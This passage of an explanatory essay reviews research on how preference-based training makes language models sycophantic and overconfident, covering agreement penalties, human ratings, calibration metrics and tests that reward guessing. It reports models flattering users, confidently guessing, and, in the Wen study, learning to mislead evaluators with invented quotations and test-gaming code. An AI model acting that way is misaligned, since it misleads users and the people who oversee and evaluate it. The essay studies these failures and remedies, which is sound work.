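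A company could test this by asking other people to judge pairs of answers that its users have already voted on. If the users chose the agreeing answer more often than the outsiders did, the difference would show how much having written the prompt affects the choice. Researchers would need to analyze prompts in which the user was right separately, because choosing the agreeing answer is not a mistake in those cases.

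### A penalty for agreement

A developer who can't remove the preference from the data could change the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λ, if the answer agrees with the user's false belief

They derive the smallest penalty, λ, that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It is ln(m1 / m0) / β, or zero if training wouldn't have increased sycophancy anyway. If every agreeing answer had a reward 0.48 higher than every correction, λ would be exactly 0.48. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this penalty changes the trained model the least. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts, which prevents an increase on average.

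The penalty needs software that can detect agreement. This is hard because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can mildly endorse that belief by leaving out the objections. If the detector misses such answers, training will favour them, because they get the reward for agreement and avoid the penalty. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, because a penalty for all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

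Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the selected answers less sycophantic. Even a perfect penalty of this kind would only keep sycophancy at its starting level, so it wouldn't remove the deference that Yao and colleagues found in pretrained models.

Sharma and colleagues added a user request for truthful answers to each conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored it. Selecting answers by these scores led to less sycophancy than selecting by the original scores. Apparently the reward model could identify many of the truthful answers but didn't give truth enough weight by default.

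### How people rate agreement

Recent experiments on personal advice confirm that people often like agreement, but the results differ on how much of it people want. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

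Participants rated the quality of approving replies 9% to 15% higher. They were also 13% more willing to return for similar advice in the experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give percentages. The approving replies made them more convinced that they had been right in the conflict and less willing to apologise or make amends. A warm, informal style made no difference to these effects on judgement, so friendliness doesn't explain them.

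In a 2025 preprint covering two of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues explain that they instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but the experiments included no neutral reply for comparison.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three sets of instructions, or none. One set told it to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, and the other two asked for mild or extreme sycophancy. In a test where a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the model ended up correct 81.9% of the time when told to prioritize accuracy, 59.6% with no instructions, and 8.7% when told to be extremely sycophantic.

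Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they gave the accurate version an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without instructions. Neither sycophantic version got significantly higher ratings than the version without instructions, but that version was already fairly agreeable.

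The instructions changed both the accurate version's manner and its disagreement, so people may have disliked only the manner. The discussions were also about matters of opinion, so the participants weren't choosing falsehoods over facts. In a separate experiment on writing emails, the final drafts were about equally good whichever version had given the feedback.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) provides clearer evidence that the preference for agreement has a limit. Participants read replies ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose as replies became more supportive, peaked for replies that combined some validation with balanced analysis, and fell in most conditions once replies became sycophantic. Participants tolerated more validation in some conflicts about close relationships.

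If people approve most of moderate support, feedback training shouldn't produce extreme flattery as long as the reward model has learned where approval peaks. But a reward model trained mostly on comparisons between critical and moderately supportive answers might learn only that more support is better. Strong optimisation could then make the language model much more supportive than people like.

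When people choose for themselves, they seem to care more about feeling understood than about getting better advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system. Of these, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice.

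People can't mark a response down for sycophancy they don't notice, and it isn't clear how often they notice it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants readily distinguished highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones in conversations about personal and moral matters. But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment on problem-solving, most participants didn't notice any difference and rated both kinds about equally helpful and reliable. Flattery about a quarrel may be easier to recognise than agreement with a mistaken idea about a technical problem, especially for a beginner.

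### What the lookup belief could add

Participants in these experiments were not asked whether they thought the system looked things up. People might like a system's agreement for the same reasons they like a friend's. Believing that the system looks things up could strengthen this preference if it made agreement seem like independent confirmation.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how a sycophantic AI could mislead even a perfectly logical user. The user forms a hypothesis about some pattern in the world, and the AI supplies examples. If the examples come from the world, the user gradually approaches the truth. If the AI chooses examples that fit the hypothesis, but the user assumes they come from the world, the user grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. A person who thinks a chatbot consults a record makes much the same assumption.

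But a record that can confirm a belief can also refute it. Suppose a user is 60% sure of something and might hold either of two ideas about the chatbot. The numbers are invented, but the last three rows follow from the others by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

| | Expects a lookup | Expects generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the chatbot would agree if the user is right | 90% | 60% |
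| Thinks the chatbot would agree if the user is wrong | 10% | 40% |
| Chance they give an agreeing answer of being correct | 93% | 69% |
| Chance they give a correction of being correct | 86% | 50% |
| Advantage for the agreeing answer | 7 points | 19 points |

The user who expects a lookup trusts agreement more, as the hypothesis predicts, but their trust in a correction rises even more, so agreement has a smaller advantage. If this user gave a thumbs up to answers that seemed correct, the lookup belief would make their feedback favour sycophancy less. If they saw an agreeing answer and a correction side by side and trusted both equally, the two would cancel out, and they would again be 60% sure of their original view, whatever they believed about the chatbot.

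Real people may not weigh evidence so evenly. A user who thinks the chatbot found its answer on the web can accept agreement as confirmation but dismiss a correction as coming from a bad website. Respondents in Kelley and colleagues' survey blamed a chatbot's errors on its sources. If users dismiss corrections this way, the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers would increase the reward for agreement, so the belief's effect could go in either direction.

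The available evidence doesn't settle the matter. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI system. Participants rated replies more highly when told they came from a person, but approval changed their view of the conflict about equally in both groups. Approval had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective, which fits the idea that people treat agreement from an apparently neutral source as confirmation. But the researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it, and someone can see an AI system as objective without thinking it looks anything up.

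There is also some evidence for the opposite effect. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a study in which people saw chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so were less resistant to views that conflicted with their own. If the lookup belief contributes to that impression of neutrality, it could make users more willing to accept corrections.

Telling people about sycophancy may affect their ratings more than their judgement. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people perceived a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its effect on them. Feedback training relies on ratings, so a label might improve the preference data even if the raters remained just as easy to influence.

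## What feedback training does to calibration

The hypothesis also predicts that feedback training makes models overconfident. "Confidence" can mean three things, and training can change one without changing the others. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The model's internal probability is the number it computes for "Canberra", perhaps 0.95. Its stated confidence is what it writes if someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%". The reader's confidence is how likely the user thinks the answer is to be correct. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers were often too confident in the models' answers, even though the models' internal probabilities were a fairly good guide to which answers were wrong.

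### Measuring calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use two standard measures. For expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

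The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over individual answers, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both measures.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table shows three ways it could have assigned its confidence.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers and 60% on the other five, with three right in each group | 0.15 | 0.285 |
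| 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% on the six right answers and 30% on the four wrong ones | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The model that gives 60% every time has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. The model in the last row has the worst ECE but would be by far the most useful to a reader. ECE can also improve just because a model gets more questions right, which matters for several results below.

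*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were correct, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

### Internal probabilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after feedback training. OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and compared the probability it assigned to each option with how often that option was correct. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but they matched much less well after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining.

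This comparison covers one model, GPT-4, from 2023. Its post-training included automated safety rewards as well as human feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of people's preferences. In the same report, RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model can evidently become more truthful and less well calibrated during the same process.

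*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the training stages better by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. For this model, at least, the pretrained version and a version trained on example answers were both better calibrated than one also trained directly on preference data.

Pretraining penalises a model for every probability that doesn't match the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a pretrained model's probabilities for a large group of texts were all too high, scaling them down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error. Feedback training has no such correction, because it rewards the answer and not the probability behind it. A model can therefore become less calibrated even if the people or systems supplying the preferences made no mistake.

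Even raters who were always right could produce an overconfident model. Suppose that on some set of questions, a pretrained model gives its first choice a probability of 70% and its second choice 30%, and each is correct that often. Raters compare the two and always pick the correct one, so the first choice wins 70% of comparisons. If the reward model can't identify the questions where the second choice is correct, it scores the first choice 0.85 higher on every question. With an optimisation pressure of 2, the trained model gives its first choice a probability of 93%, though that choice is still correct only 70% of the time.

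The trained model nevertheless gets 67% of these questions right, compared with 58% before training, because it picks its second choice less often. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement.

Researchers can recalibrate a model's internal probabilities after feedback training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model as a reference for adjusting GPT-4o's probabilities, which reduced its expected calibration error from 0.21 to 0.07. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains the model further to improve its calibration. Adjusting the probabilities alone doesn't change what GPT-4o writes, so its readers would be as confident as before.

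### Stated confidence

Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found that the stated confidence of models trained with RLHF can be better calibrated than their internal probabilities. But feedback training can also inflate stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. Models with feedback training gave mostly high ratings, while earlier versions of the same models gave a wider range.

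Leng and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of identical answers, attaching a random confidence rating between 7 and 10 to one copy and between 0 and 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave the copy with the high rating a better score, even when the test set marked the answer as worse than an alternative.

This fits with the low scores that reward models give to hedged answers, but raters probably didn't teach it directly. Leng and colleagues point out that preference data generally doesn't include answers with confidence ratings. The reward models presumably learned a broader pattern, such as an association between confident wording and the answers raters chose, and applied it to confidence ratings, which nobody had judged.

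Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One trains the reward model further on copies of preferred and rejected answers, so that it scores high ratings higher on preferred answers and low ratings higher on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer with its confidence rating removed, "average" is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer whose reward is 1 above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence. An answer whose reward is 1 below average loses 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence, but gains 0.8 if it states 10%.

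On a test of common-sense questions, a Llama model had an expected calibration error of 0.17 after standard training, 0.12 with the first correction and 0.05 with the second. Its accuracy stayed at 76% to 77%. However, both corrections use reward as a measure of quality. If raters preferred a wrong answer because it sounded certain, either correction would teach the model to be more confident in it.

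Leng and colleagues also write that standard RLHF worsened calibration, but in their results the Llama model's calibration mostly improved, with ECE falling in nine of twelve comparisons. For a Mistral model, the changes were mostly small and went both ways. The Llama model's ECE fell most on mathematics problems that it solved step by step, from 0.44 to 0.26, as accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. We would expect these two changes to be almost the same size, as they are, if the model had kept stating the same high confidence while getting more answers right.

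### More approval without more correct answers

The most important question for users is whether training makes readers more confident in wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models.

One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. With the passage in front of them, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own test cases. For each model, evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. They earned more for correct judgements.

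The researchers tried two reward models for the questions about passages, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on earlier evaluators' judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how the students checked code.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
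|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the model getting different questions wrong. With the second reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

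Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or used irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators thought to run.

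Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues also trained a model using actual correctness as the reward. It gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning itself.

This is strong evidence for the fourth link of the hypothesis, that training amplifies weaknesses in people's judgement. It doesn't show that the lookup belief plays a part, because these evaluators had the source text and knew they were checking an argument. People who can't easily check an answer may accept a good argument for it whether or not they hold the lookup belief. The models were also far weaker than current ones, and better models make fewer mistakes for evaluators to catch.

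### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer a rival explanation for overconfidence that doesn't depend on what raters believe. It starts in pretraining. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only if they appear often enough in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the researchers expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

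Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead of guessing, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" scores zero. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to keep the methods that produce guesses.

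Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right is then worth:

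0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

The model does better to abstain when its guess has less than a 75% chance of being right. At exactly 75%, guessing and abstaining are worth the same. At 80%, the guess is worth 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2, so the model should answer.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model 4,326 short factual questions and explained the scoring in the prompt. When the rules were equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have scored higher.

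The researchers also tried a simple remedy, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Without any scoring rule in the prompt, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who judged the remedy by accuracy alone would reject it. But when the researchers subtracted a point for each error, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 per question.

This explains why models answer when they ought to abstain. It explains less well why they leave out hedges, because a test that checks only the date gives "1096" and "I think it's 1096" the same mark. Raters' dislike of hedges could explain the omission, so both explanations may be right about different parts of the problem. Raters also mark refusals down heavily, so the two explanations overlap on why models fail to abstain. Kalai and colleagues establish what the tests reward, but not how much of any particular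 model's overconfidence comes from the tests.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues provide evidence that right-or-wrong rewards can harm calibration without any human judgement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. One version earned a point for each correct answer and nothing otherwise. Another also had to state its confidence, and the researchers subtracted its Brier score:

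reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best average result by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, and stating 90% gives 0.27. A model also can't increase its reward by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, because that gets exactly 0. Damani and colleagues prove that some other proper scoring rules, including a common logarithmic one, don't prevent this.

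| Version | Accuracy on the trained task | ECE on the trained task | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward improved ECE on the trained task, where accuracy also rose by 23 points. On other tests, accuracy barely changed and ECE got worse. Even on the trained task, this version's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking it to reason about its uncertainty before stating a number reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

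The Brier reward barely reduced accuracy, but an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still high, and Damani and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. The method also needs questions with known answers, so it can't directly teach a model how sure to be about a disputed interpretation or a piece of advice. It doesn't address whether people like the result, either. If a company trained a model this way and then on the choices of raters who dislike hedges, the second stage could undo some of the improvement in calibration.

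### Current models

Models have become much better at admitting ignorance since 2025. In November of that year, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, and the best models scored only slightly above 0. On the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, but the improvement doesn't come from an easier test, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

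The leaders differ greatly in how often they guess. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its definition implies, we can estimate the rest from the published results.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partly right or no answer | 37% | 10% |
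| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 54 | 46 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 45 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 easily has the highest accuracy. But when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. With a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, the same answers would earn it almost no points, though it might abstain more if the prompt explained the penalty.

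These results support the claim in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* that made-up answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. They also suggest that developers can make a model abstain often without giving up human feedback, which remains central to training. But the test measures only whether models answer, not how they word their answers or how confident readers are afterwards. A model that abstains from every question it is likely to get wrong could safely state its other answers plainly, but a model that guesses more needs to hedge so that users can tell which answers are guesses.

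Some developers now report scores that penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's early 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as a source for a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. This score still encourages a model to guess whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, which is too low a threshold for a question about something like a lift's capacity.

### Do confident answers strengthen the lookup belief?

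The last step in the hypothesis is that confident answers reinforce users' belief that the chatbot looks up its answers, because little in them conflicts with that belief. Inconsistent answers might weaken it, since someone who asks the same question twice and gets two different dates has a reason to doubt that the chatbot is reading from a record.

Feedback training can make users less likely to see a chatbot give different answers to the same question. In the example with two possible answers, the pretrained model would give the same answer twice 58% of the time and the trained model 86% of the time, although the trained model's most likely answer is right no more often. Users might take that agreement as a sign of reliability, as some of Swoopes and colleagues' participants did, even if the chatbot kept repeating a mistake.

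Better calibration wouldn't necessarily weaken the belief. *DiCal* (2026), which proposes another way to repair internal probabilities, warns that better calibration may increase users' trust in answers that can still be wrong. Even an accurate hedge would fit what users already believed if they took it as a sign of a failed search.

The most relevant experiments followed people for only a short time. In Zhou and colleagues' study, players kept relying too much on an overconfident agent for the rest of a 50-round game. In Vanderlyn and colleagues' study, participants gave up one expectation after three conversations with a system that plainly didn't meet it. Neither study measured the lookup belief or resembled months of everyday use.

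The Searchlight survey provides some indirect evidence against a large effect. If using chatbots greatly strengthened the lookup belief, regular users should hold it more often than others, but they chose the database about as often as everyone else. A single survey can't show how anyone's belief changed, though. For example, people who understood the technology better may have started using it sooner, and years of confident answers could then have moved them towards the public average.

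A longitudinal study could settle this by randomly giving new users one of two versions of the same chatbot, both with web search turned off. The versions would make the same claims, but one would add a hedge whenever its internal probability was low. At the start and again after several months, researchers would ask users the PatchLens question about how the chatbot produced a particular answer. They would need to keep asking people who had stopped using the chatbot, because users who dislike hedges might abandon the version that has them. Those users may also be the ones who most expect the chatbot to look up its answers.
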